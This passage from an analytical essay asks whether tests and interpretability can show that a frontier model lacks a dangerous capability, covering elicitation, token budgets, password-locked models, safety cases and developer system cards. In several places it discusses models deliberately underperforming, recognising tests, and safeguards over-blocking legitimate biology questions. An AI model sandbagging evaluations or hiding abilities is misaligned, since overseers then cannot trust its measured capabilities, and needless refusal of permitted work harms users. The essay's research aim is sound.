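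The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has looked for estimates that are less demanding than proofs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often random inputs would make transformers with one, two and four layers output a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, too rare to measure by ordinary sampling within their computing limit.

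One of their methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token likely, then corrects for the search favoring those inputs. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability under the search, each success counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The other method fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates to values more extreme than any in the sample. Both methods involve running the model. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the output, so it would fail when only a prompt that nobody can find produces it, which is the case that matters most.

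ARC's later work shows how hard it is to fully understand even a very small network. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 weights, though ARC had made substantial progress on another with 432. ARC's standard is demanding, because it requires an explanation good enough to predict a network's accuracy. But showing that a capability is absent seems to require a standard at least this high.

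Researchers can predict a network's performance from its weights without understanding them. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained 120,000 small image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, and measured their accuracy. They then trained a separate program to predict accuracy from simple statistics of the weights, such as the average and spread in each layer. On networks it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy.

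This is the clearest case of a method that works from finished weights and has a known error rate. It worked because the researchers had already run thousands of very similar networks. Frontier models are few, expensive and different from one another, so nobody could assemble a comparable collection. Another limitation is that the predictor estimated average accuracy on a set of images, and a model's average score is weak evidence of whether it has a particular skill.

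### How much of a large model researchers can read

Interpretability research on full-sized language models has advanced quickly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the long-standard view that single neurons, a network's individual computing units, mix many unrelated concepts and so are hard to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if we consider their positive and negative activity separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

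If these findings hold for other models, they should help in verifying that a capability is absent, because a network with readable parts should be easier to analyse. But knowing what each neuron mostly does is not enough. If 10% of a million neurons have no single main function, a proof would have to allow for whatever those 100,000 might do. A skill such as finding software flaws may also depend on many ordinary neurons working together, none of them specific to security. Like the components of the mail-reading assistant, they could each have a harmless description and still produce a dangerous result in combination.

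Most of these methods also require running the model. To find out what a neuron does, researchers typically feed the network a large amount of text and look at the passages that activate the neuron most. They also train other common tools, such as probes, on recorded activity. The resulting descriptions therefore depend on the inputs researchers chose, and a neuron might also respond to something they never tried. Some analyses use only the weights, for example to calculate which output tokens a neuron makes more likely, but these usually explain small parts of a network rather than everything it can do.

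A capability might be hard to see because the network is complicated, or because someone hid it deliberately. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a dishonest trainer could hide behaviour in the weights of some kinds of model so that no efficient inspection would detect it.

A test that the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed in 2023 illustrates how far researchers are from being able to check a model without running it. Before deploying a model, developers would receive several hundred varied prompts from a government and would have to predict the model's next-token probabilities without running it. They could use another AI to help only if they could predict that AI's outputs equally well. The average error of their predictions would have to stay within a fixed limit.

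Turner thought that even a two-layer language model with 6.3 million weights was probably out of reach without a serious effort and a breakthrough in interpretability. Turner no longer endorses the proposal because he no longer believes that pretraining a sufficiently large language model is inherently dangerous. That affects whether such a strict test is needed, but doesn't make the test any easier. Even so, the test is much less demanding than verifying that a capability is absent. It involves one token for each of a few hundred prompts, whereas a proof of absence would have to cover whole replies to every prompt a user might try.

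## If the model is run in tests and fails, is the capability absent?

A developer who can't read a model's abilities off its weights can still give the model a task and see what it does. If it breaks into a test computer, it can break into at least some computers of that kind. Barnett and Thiergart call such a result conclusive, and no forecast from training data, compute or loss gives as firm a lower bound on the model's abilities. But that bound may not extend far beyond the test. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a security test will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but its score may not carry over to real targets, which don't come from that set.

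Barnett and Thiergart argue that failed tests give no upper bound on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to check elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its best performance. They add that a failure to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. They are right about upper bounds if a bound has to be a proof, since the capability might appear in a set-up that nobody tried. But the strength of the evidence depends on what the testers did try.

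### Poor equipment and unwilling models

Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a security test that includes buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Researchers on Project Naptime then ran the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several. Treating the first result as a ceiling would have underestimated the model by a factor of 20. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the example is still instructive because the improvement required no change to the model's weights.

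This was a large jump, but smaller ones were common. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveyed ways of improving a trained model, such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and small amounts of further training. It compared them by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. If an improvement makes a model trained with compute C perform as well as an unimproved model trained with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

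Most of the improvements raised performance more than training with five times as much compute would have, and some more than training with 20 times as much. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-weight model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. On one set of language tests, showing a model a few solved examples in the prompt helped as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, and it required no training. Where further training was necessary, it typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

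Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains were specific to certain tasks. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models, so a competent tester in 2026 would probably use chain of thought and tools. But the tester can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet, and users may have them a year later.

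Testers can allow for weaknesses that someone else might soon fix. Beth Barnes, who led the team that tested GPT-4 before its release, described some ways of doing this in a June 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*. The team had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as the browser and followed commands such as "click on this". The team expected proper browsing tools to arrive soon, and they had by the time of the interview. Testers also corrected some of the model's mistakes by hand, such as made-up facts, and sometimes had it suggest several next steps so that a person could choose the best. If the model still failed with this help, the failure didn't depend on those fixable weaknesses.

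Barnes says that none of this had so far improved the models very much on the tasks that concerned the team. That is some evidence that the models really were too weak, and a reminder that better elicitation doesn't always turn a failure into a success. The size of the safety margin is still a matter of judgement, because testers have to guess which mistakes will be easy to fix.

Models can also fail because they don't attempt the task. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and Barnes points out that a model may say it can't do something whether or not it can. A product's filter may also block an answer before the tester sees it. A tester with access only to the public product might therefore see many refusals and learn almost nothing about the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators versions without safety training, which attackers would not normally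 have.

A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Frontier models now often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's figures, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, suggest that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let that influence a choice, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The audit examined behaviour rather than capability, and a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily underperform in it. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, so it's hard to know how far to discount the results.

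### Stopping too soon

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, mainly to save money. Until late 2025 these limits made little difference in security tests, because models tended to lose track of long tasks and gained little from extra tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, in which recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as failures.

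A fixed token limit affects the longest tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. AISI's test The Last Ones is a simulated network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into completely. No model did this with fewer than 30 million tokens.

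AISI also estimates how long a security task, measured by the time a person would need, a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. Still, this roughly sevenfold difference shows how much a failure can depend on the token budget. In another AISI study, of seven models released up to February 2026, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off and no special skill required of the user.

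Other subjects show much less improvement. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the budget for six frontier models on five tests outside security. These are the average gains over the top of the usual range:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
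| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Some of the gains are small because the usual token budgets for the two software tests were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on those tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

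A performance curve that levels off is better evidence of a limit than a single low score. On The Last Ones, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well short of the goal, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. They also warn that this kind of plateau applies only to the set-up tested, and that a different scaffold or way of dividing up the tokens might still produce gains.

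Feedback is one such difference. When the models could submit many answers to Humanity's Last Exam without learning whether any were right, their success rate rose by 9.3 points from the first submission to the last. When they learned after each answer whether it was right, the rate rose by 25.2 points. Such feedback may be slow or unavailable for a medical diagnosis, but a hacker gets it immediately because an attempt to break in either works or fails.

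A model may also give up before it has used its budget. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) describes agents that tried to exploit software flaws and periodically restarted from their own summaries. Some summaries declared a step impossible, and agents that restarted from these stopped sooner on average. Yet in 43 cases one model went on to achieve a step it had judged impossible, and another did so in 18. The judgements had some value, since the models achieved such steps about half as often as when they had made no such judgement. But a model's report that it can't do something is not enough to rule it out.

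### Three hundred failures

Suppose that a tester has dealt with all these problems and the model still fails 300 times in a row. As with the 300 games of chess, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce such a run only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). More generally, K failures in a row give a 95% upper bound of about 3/K, because this is the value of p at which:

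(1 − p)^K ≈ 0.05

A rate below 1% sounds low, but a user can try more than once. If the rate is 1%, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

Even after 300 straight failures, a persistent user might still be almost certain to succeed. To be 95% confident that a user with 500 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 1 in 10,000, which takes about 29,000 straight failures. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so the test would cost roughly $290,000 for a single task. A large developer could afford this for a few tasks, but not for every task of concern with every promising prompt.

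Researchers use different standards for deciding that a model lacks a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, separates tasks that a model solves reliably from those where success is effectively impossible, and mentions 128 attempts as an example of a large sample. If a model fails all 128, its success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the upper bound at 95% confidence), and at that rate 500 attempts would almost certainly include a success. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model would ever solve it with unlimited attempts. That definition is clear, but no finite number of failures could show that a problem is beyond the model's capability.

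Rare successes matter in practice. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in existing software, one open-weight model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000.

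The share of solved problems usually kept rising as the number of attempts grew over several orders of magnitude. We would expect this if each problem i has its own success rate p_i, so that the expected share solved after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. The first ten attempts mostly solve problems with high rates, and later attempts add problems with rates of 1 in 100, then 1 in 1,000. A tester who made ten attempts at each problem would record many problems as "cannot solve" that the model would solve with more attempts.

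Eight models in the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion weights, solved none of the competition programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. The result gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the chance of solving each problem in one attempt with that prompt. This is fairly strong evidence that the models lacked the ability, much stronger than a single zero score would be. But the smallest Gemma model's single-attempt score was 0.02%, which could also be mistaken for zero.

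Making many attempts helps a user only if the user can recognise one that worked. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model had produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems after 100 attempts and for 98.4% after 10,000. Choosing the final answer by majority vote or with another model's ratings improved results over the same range by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%. The 99.3% in the example above therefore applies directly to tasks with a quick and reliable check, such as making a program crash. If the task is to plan a laboratory experiment, 500 attempts might produce only one good plan, and finding it could take years of laboratory work.

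### What the bound assumes

The 3/K bound assumes that the failures are independent and that later attempts resemble the ones in the test. The second assumption can fail if the later tasks or prompts differ from those tested. If the tester took 300 different programs at random from a large collection and the model failed to break any of them, its average success rate over the collection is probably below 1%. But the model could have a small chance of breaking each program, or it could always break 1 program in 150. In the second case, an attacker who can choose the target needs only one of the programs that the model always breaks.

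The same applies to prompts, and prompts from outside the tested collection are a bigger problem because the bound doesn't cover them at all. A real user whose first 50 prompts fail will also learn from them and write the next one differently, so that prompt is no longer a random draw from the collection.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information out of failed attempts. They measured the probability that each prompt would produce the unwanted output, even when it hadn't done so yet. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they found that it roughly follows a power law, where c and d are constants fitted to the test results:

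−ln Q(n) ≈ c n^(−d)

For example, suppose that the best prompt in 100 works with a probability of about 0.03%, and the best in 1,000 with a probability of 1.8%. The negative natural log of this probability, −ln Q, then falls from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, the best prompt in 10,000 works 14% of the time, and the best in 100,000 works 37% of the time. A tester who took one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would probably see no successes, even though the probabilities would already be evidence that a much larger group of users would find a prompt that works.

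Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the highest probability about a third of the time, while a simpler statistical method underestimated it 72% of the time.

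This is progress on the problem of scale, and it gives an error rate, which most arguments about absence lack. But it assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of an answer the researchers had written in advance. That works for testing whether a model will reveal a known recipe, but it's less helpful for a skill such as finding new software flaws, where the tester doesn't have the answer.

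Some capabilities go untested because nobody thinks of them. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that people have missed. They also worry about models that can do parts of a dangerous task and might learn the rest from material in the prompt. Testing for this would mean trying combinations of skills as well as single skills, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 50 skills, there are 19,600 ways to choose three.

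### Training the model to succeed

The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that testers can train the model on the task as well as prompt it. If the model still fails after training with good examples or rewards for success, a bad prompt or a habit of refusing is a much less likely explanation. Training can also bring out abilities that no known prompt would reveal.

To find out how well this works, researchers need models with hidden abilities they already know about. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding task, a 7-billion-weight model wrote good programs when given the password and otherwise imitated a 1-billion-weight model. The researchers then tried to recover the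 hidden ability without the password.

Training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of a hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one kind of problem usually restored performance on the others too, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password. In a separate experiment with very small models, abilities hidden from the start of training could also be recovered, but this took two to four times as many examples as recovering those hidden afterwards.

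In 2025, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to recover by adding circuit breaking, the suppression method that had worn off quickly in *Deep Ignorance*. Good prompts could still elicit correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered the ability to write code. Both studies therefore support training as the main test, and the second shows that testing with prompts alone can miss an ability that training would find.

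A failure after training is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if training would usually have revealed it. If a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden skill, and good prompts would reveal such a skill half the time, a failure with those prompts lowers the chance to 11% (0.10/0.90). If training would reveal it 95% of the time, a failure after training lowers the chance to about 1.2% (0.01/0.81). Failures can therefore be good evidence of absence, and experiments with known hidden abilities are at least the beginning of a principled way to check elicitation.

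The 95% is the weak point in this calculation, because a success rate measured on password-locked models could be too optimistic for a frontier model. A model that reveals its ability when given a single password may be much easier to unlock than one whose ability is hidden in a more complicated way. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to perform well on the tasks before hiding the ability, which may have made it unusually easy to recover.

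The quality of the training examples also matters. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a mediocre model, they outperformed that model but often stayed far below their hidden ability, and more examples didn't help. The researchers point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

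If good examples aren't available but the tester can recognise success, the tester can use reinforcement learning instead. In one of the methods that Greenblatt and colleagues used, the model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever found a good solution. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would produce about six successes in the first round. One that succeeds once in a million would have only about a 3% chance of even one success in all 32,000 attempts, unless something else improved its performance first. Without any successes to reward, the training can't strengthen the right behaviour, and the model may look exactly like one that lacks the ability.

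Successful training has the opposite problem, because it may have taught the model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) places the possibilities on a scale. At one end, training makes common behaviour more reliable or rare behaviour more frequent. Further along, it leads the model to strategies it could not practically have reached before, and at the far end the model needs new information or tools. This distinction matters for understanding the original model, but less for deciding whether the model is safe to release, since a user who can repeat the training will get the capability either way.

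Barnett and Thiergart accept that training might expose deliberate underperformance on tasks where people can supply examples, such as exploiting known kinds of software flaw. But a model might find a kind of flaw that no human has identified, and "We can't train on examples we don't have." Training with rewards could fill part of this gap, because a program can check whether an attack works, so a model could discover a new method without anyone demonstrating it. Checking a model's design for a dangerous experiment, however, might require running the experiment. Training is therefore a much better test of absence for some skills than for others, and it's weakest for abilities beyond the testers' own.

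Barnett and Thiergart also allow that tests could in principle assess how people might misuse an existing model, if the testers are better than the attackers at finding and using its abilities. Such tests would give an upper bound on what a particular group could do with the model, though Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can establish a general one. A well-funded team that has trained the model directly on a task and failed has good reason to think that an amateur with ordinary access will fail too. It has much less reason to expect failure from a government with its own specialists, particularly one that can steal the weights. The bound also weakens as scaffolds and tools improve. Barnes expected that capabilities might be very different a year later "even if the labs don't do anything".

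## What do developers and regulators rely on instead?

A developer whose model has failed every test for a dangerous skill still has to decide whether to release it. The developer can set out its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea from other industries to AI. They ask the developer to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below an agreed limit, for example 0.1%. This standard is weaker than proof, but it is still hard to meet when the argument depends on what a model can't do.

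### How an inability argument works

The most direct kind of safety case is an inability argument, in which developers argue that the system could not cause a particular harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. They start by specifying the harm, such as someone using the model to make a weapon that could kill thousands of people. A red team, whose members play the attackers, then works out strategies that users or the model itself could use to cause that harm if nothing restricted them. The red team also designs proxy tasks that any model capable of carrying out those strategies should be able to do. A proxy for growing a dangerous virus might be planning the same laboratory steps with a harmless one.

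Testers then fine-tune the model on the proxy tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and the developer can continue the argument only if the model still fails. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability, that the model won't acquire it through learning or modification while in use, and that the red team was about as good as real users at finding strategies.

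Let S mean that the model can carry out at least one of the listed strategies, and T that it can do the proxy tasks. The core of the argument is:

S ⇒ T, ¬T, therefore ¬S

The logic is valid, but the tests provide direct evidence only about ¬T. Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities give some evidence about whether fine-tuning would have revealed T. The claim that S requires T is an expert's judgement about how the harm would happen, and ¬S covers only the strategies that the red team listed.

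Clymer and colleagues think the comparison between the red team and real users could be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy or find the best scaffold. To allow for later improvement, they suggest that the developer either argue from a forecast that scaffolds will improve too little to make the model dangerous, or monitor progress and reassess the model. Reassessment helps only while the developer can still withdraw the model.

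Small doubts about each premise also accumulate. If six independent premises each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 74% (0.95^6). If any premise is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect safety, though a catastrophe need not follow. Still, it is hard to see how such judgements alone could support a figure like 0.1%.

OpenAI made a similar argument when it released an open-weight model in August 2025. Before the release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level in both subjects. This was a serious attempt at elicitation, and it covered the further training an attacker could do, but the conclusion depended on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

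### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, without having established that the model had reached a capability threshold that required them. One such threshold in its policy at the time covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy also required the protections if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had made that determination for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but couldn't do so for Opus 4.

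Under the rule, a capability that could not be ruled out was therefore treated as present. Anthropic added classifiers that monitor users' inputs and the model's replies and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A frontier model's weights are so large that copying them out under such a limit would take a long time, giving the developer a chance to notice.

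The same decision included a claim of absence, since Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection above ASL-3.

OpenAI did something similar in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the next level, Critical, also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

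### One level present and the next absent

By September 2026 Anthropic had divided chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

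Most of the detailed grounds are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, because Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 0.221. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA manufacturers' screening. It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic doubts that this test tracks real success.

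These results don't show that a science graduate using the model could make a weapon. But Anthropic had already treated weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities, so it would have needed a positive reason to treat a stronger one as lacking them.

The case that the model has not reached CB-2 relies more on people's judgments of its work. Biology experts gave its usefulness a median rating of 2 on a scale where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, and no expert had yet given any model that top rating. Red-teamers found that the model rarely had new ideas, made order-of-magnitude scaling errors, and gave yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace scarce experts. It found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the same weaknesses.

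However, there is also evidence that a language model can make up for missing expertise, which is what the CB-2 threshold is about. In a 16-hour exercise, five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists still had a small advantage, though, and defending crops is very different from designing a weapon.

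The red team generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training, so that refusals would not hide its abilities. Anthropic says the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version. If so, part of what looked like a limit of the model came from how Anthropic prepared it for testing.

The threshold had changed too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier wording focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet. A model could now give a moderately resourced team with expert backing a great deal of help and still count as lacking CB-2 capabilities. Perhaps for that reason, Anthropic did not rely on the absence of CB-2 capabilities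 alone and gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

### OpenAI's judgements on GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses similar capability levels, with separate biological tests for High and Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its conclusions that both versions of the model, Astra and Sol, meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. Only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's determination that the models meet these thresholds is a firmer claim than it made in 2025, when it wrote of "treating" a model as High.

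The evidence that the models are below Critical in biology is less firm. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a trial in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of Astra without safeguards. They found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats. But OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge. The trial was a reasonable test of what such an attacker would get, but it is little guide to what the model could do for a specialist who questioned it more persistently.

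In another trial, Astra carried out several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work, modifying the DNA of harmless organisms and recovering from its own mistakes. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result. Until it has one, no score on this test can count as evidence that the model is below Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the models belong at Critical but isn't confident that they don't, partly because they might be underperforming on purpose.

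A judgement that a capability is absent can also go out of date quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity. Its models could find flaws and pieces of attacks, but in testing they could not carry out complete attacks by themselves. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. The earlier judgement may well have been right about GPT-5.6, but anyone planning around it had only about two months before a model with the missing ability was on sale.

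### What it costs to assume the worst

Both companies have thus tended to assume that a model has a capability once they can no longer argue convincingly that it doesn't. This is sensible when wrongly assuming the capability is absent could be catastrophic, but much of the burden falls on legitimate users. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, it expected them to use moderately more computing power and block some legitimate questions, but the blocking later became a substantial problem. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

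SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, tracks the problem with 542 prompts written by specialists. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless prompts in October and about 57% in early November. Even then, a biologist with an ordinary question would often have received no answer.

A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous capability also has less reason to find out whether it does. Anthropic says that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold. This is a fair way to divide limited effort, but it makes the release depend almost entirely on the safeguards.

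Relying on safeguards raises the original difficulty again, because developers must now verify that no way around them exists. In what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, developers accept that the model may have the dangerous ability but claim that neither users nor the model can get around the controls. Their evidence is that a red team attacked the controls and failed, as it did with the proxy tasks. Anthropic likewise reports only that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", meaning a way of getting past the safeguards, for Opus 5.5.

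The claim about controls is still easier to manage. A developer can watch how people use a running system and repair a classifier within days of learning about a new attack. It can't do either for a stolen copy of the weights, so the control argument depends heavily on security.

### What outside reviewers could check

A company that sells a model has an interest in how these judgements come out, and both companies let outsiders test their models before release. METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It tested the model on five tasks and had 10 business days of access through an API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model. METR worked without payment and drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. METR says that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular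 threshold, and that its summary doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

Testing a model on five tasks over two weeks is not enough to rule out an unexpected strength. Anthropic accurately says that METR's external testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about AI research, which is a weaker claim than saying that METR confirmed it.

The outside review of GPT-6.2 Astra was wider. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes access to several versions, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio chose its own methods, and OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. SecureBio received the first versions on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Compared with earlier models, it found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct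 jump.

The review's most useful result came from a safeguard test that asks a model to help evade DNA screening. With the external classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early version of Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of common practice, in April 2025. The Forum describes it as a snapshot because the methods were changing quickly. Outsiders therefore had no settled industry method to check a developer's work against.

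Clymer and colleagues recommend that a competent outside group write a "risk case" against the system, and that regulators consider it alongside the developer's safety case. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry raised the concern that safety cases can omit important dangers without anyone noticing. Neither METR nor SecureBio had a mandate to write a risk case.

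### Why the law counts operations

A law has to specify which models it covers, preferably before anyone has trained or tested them. That is hard to do by listing abilities, because nobody has measured them yet. Training compute is more convenient because the developer plans it in advance, an auditor can check it against records of which chips were used and for how long, and two honest people should get roughly the same figure.

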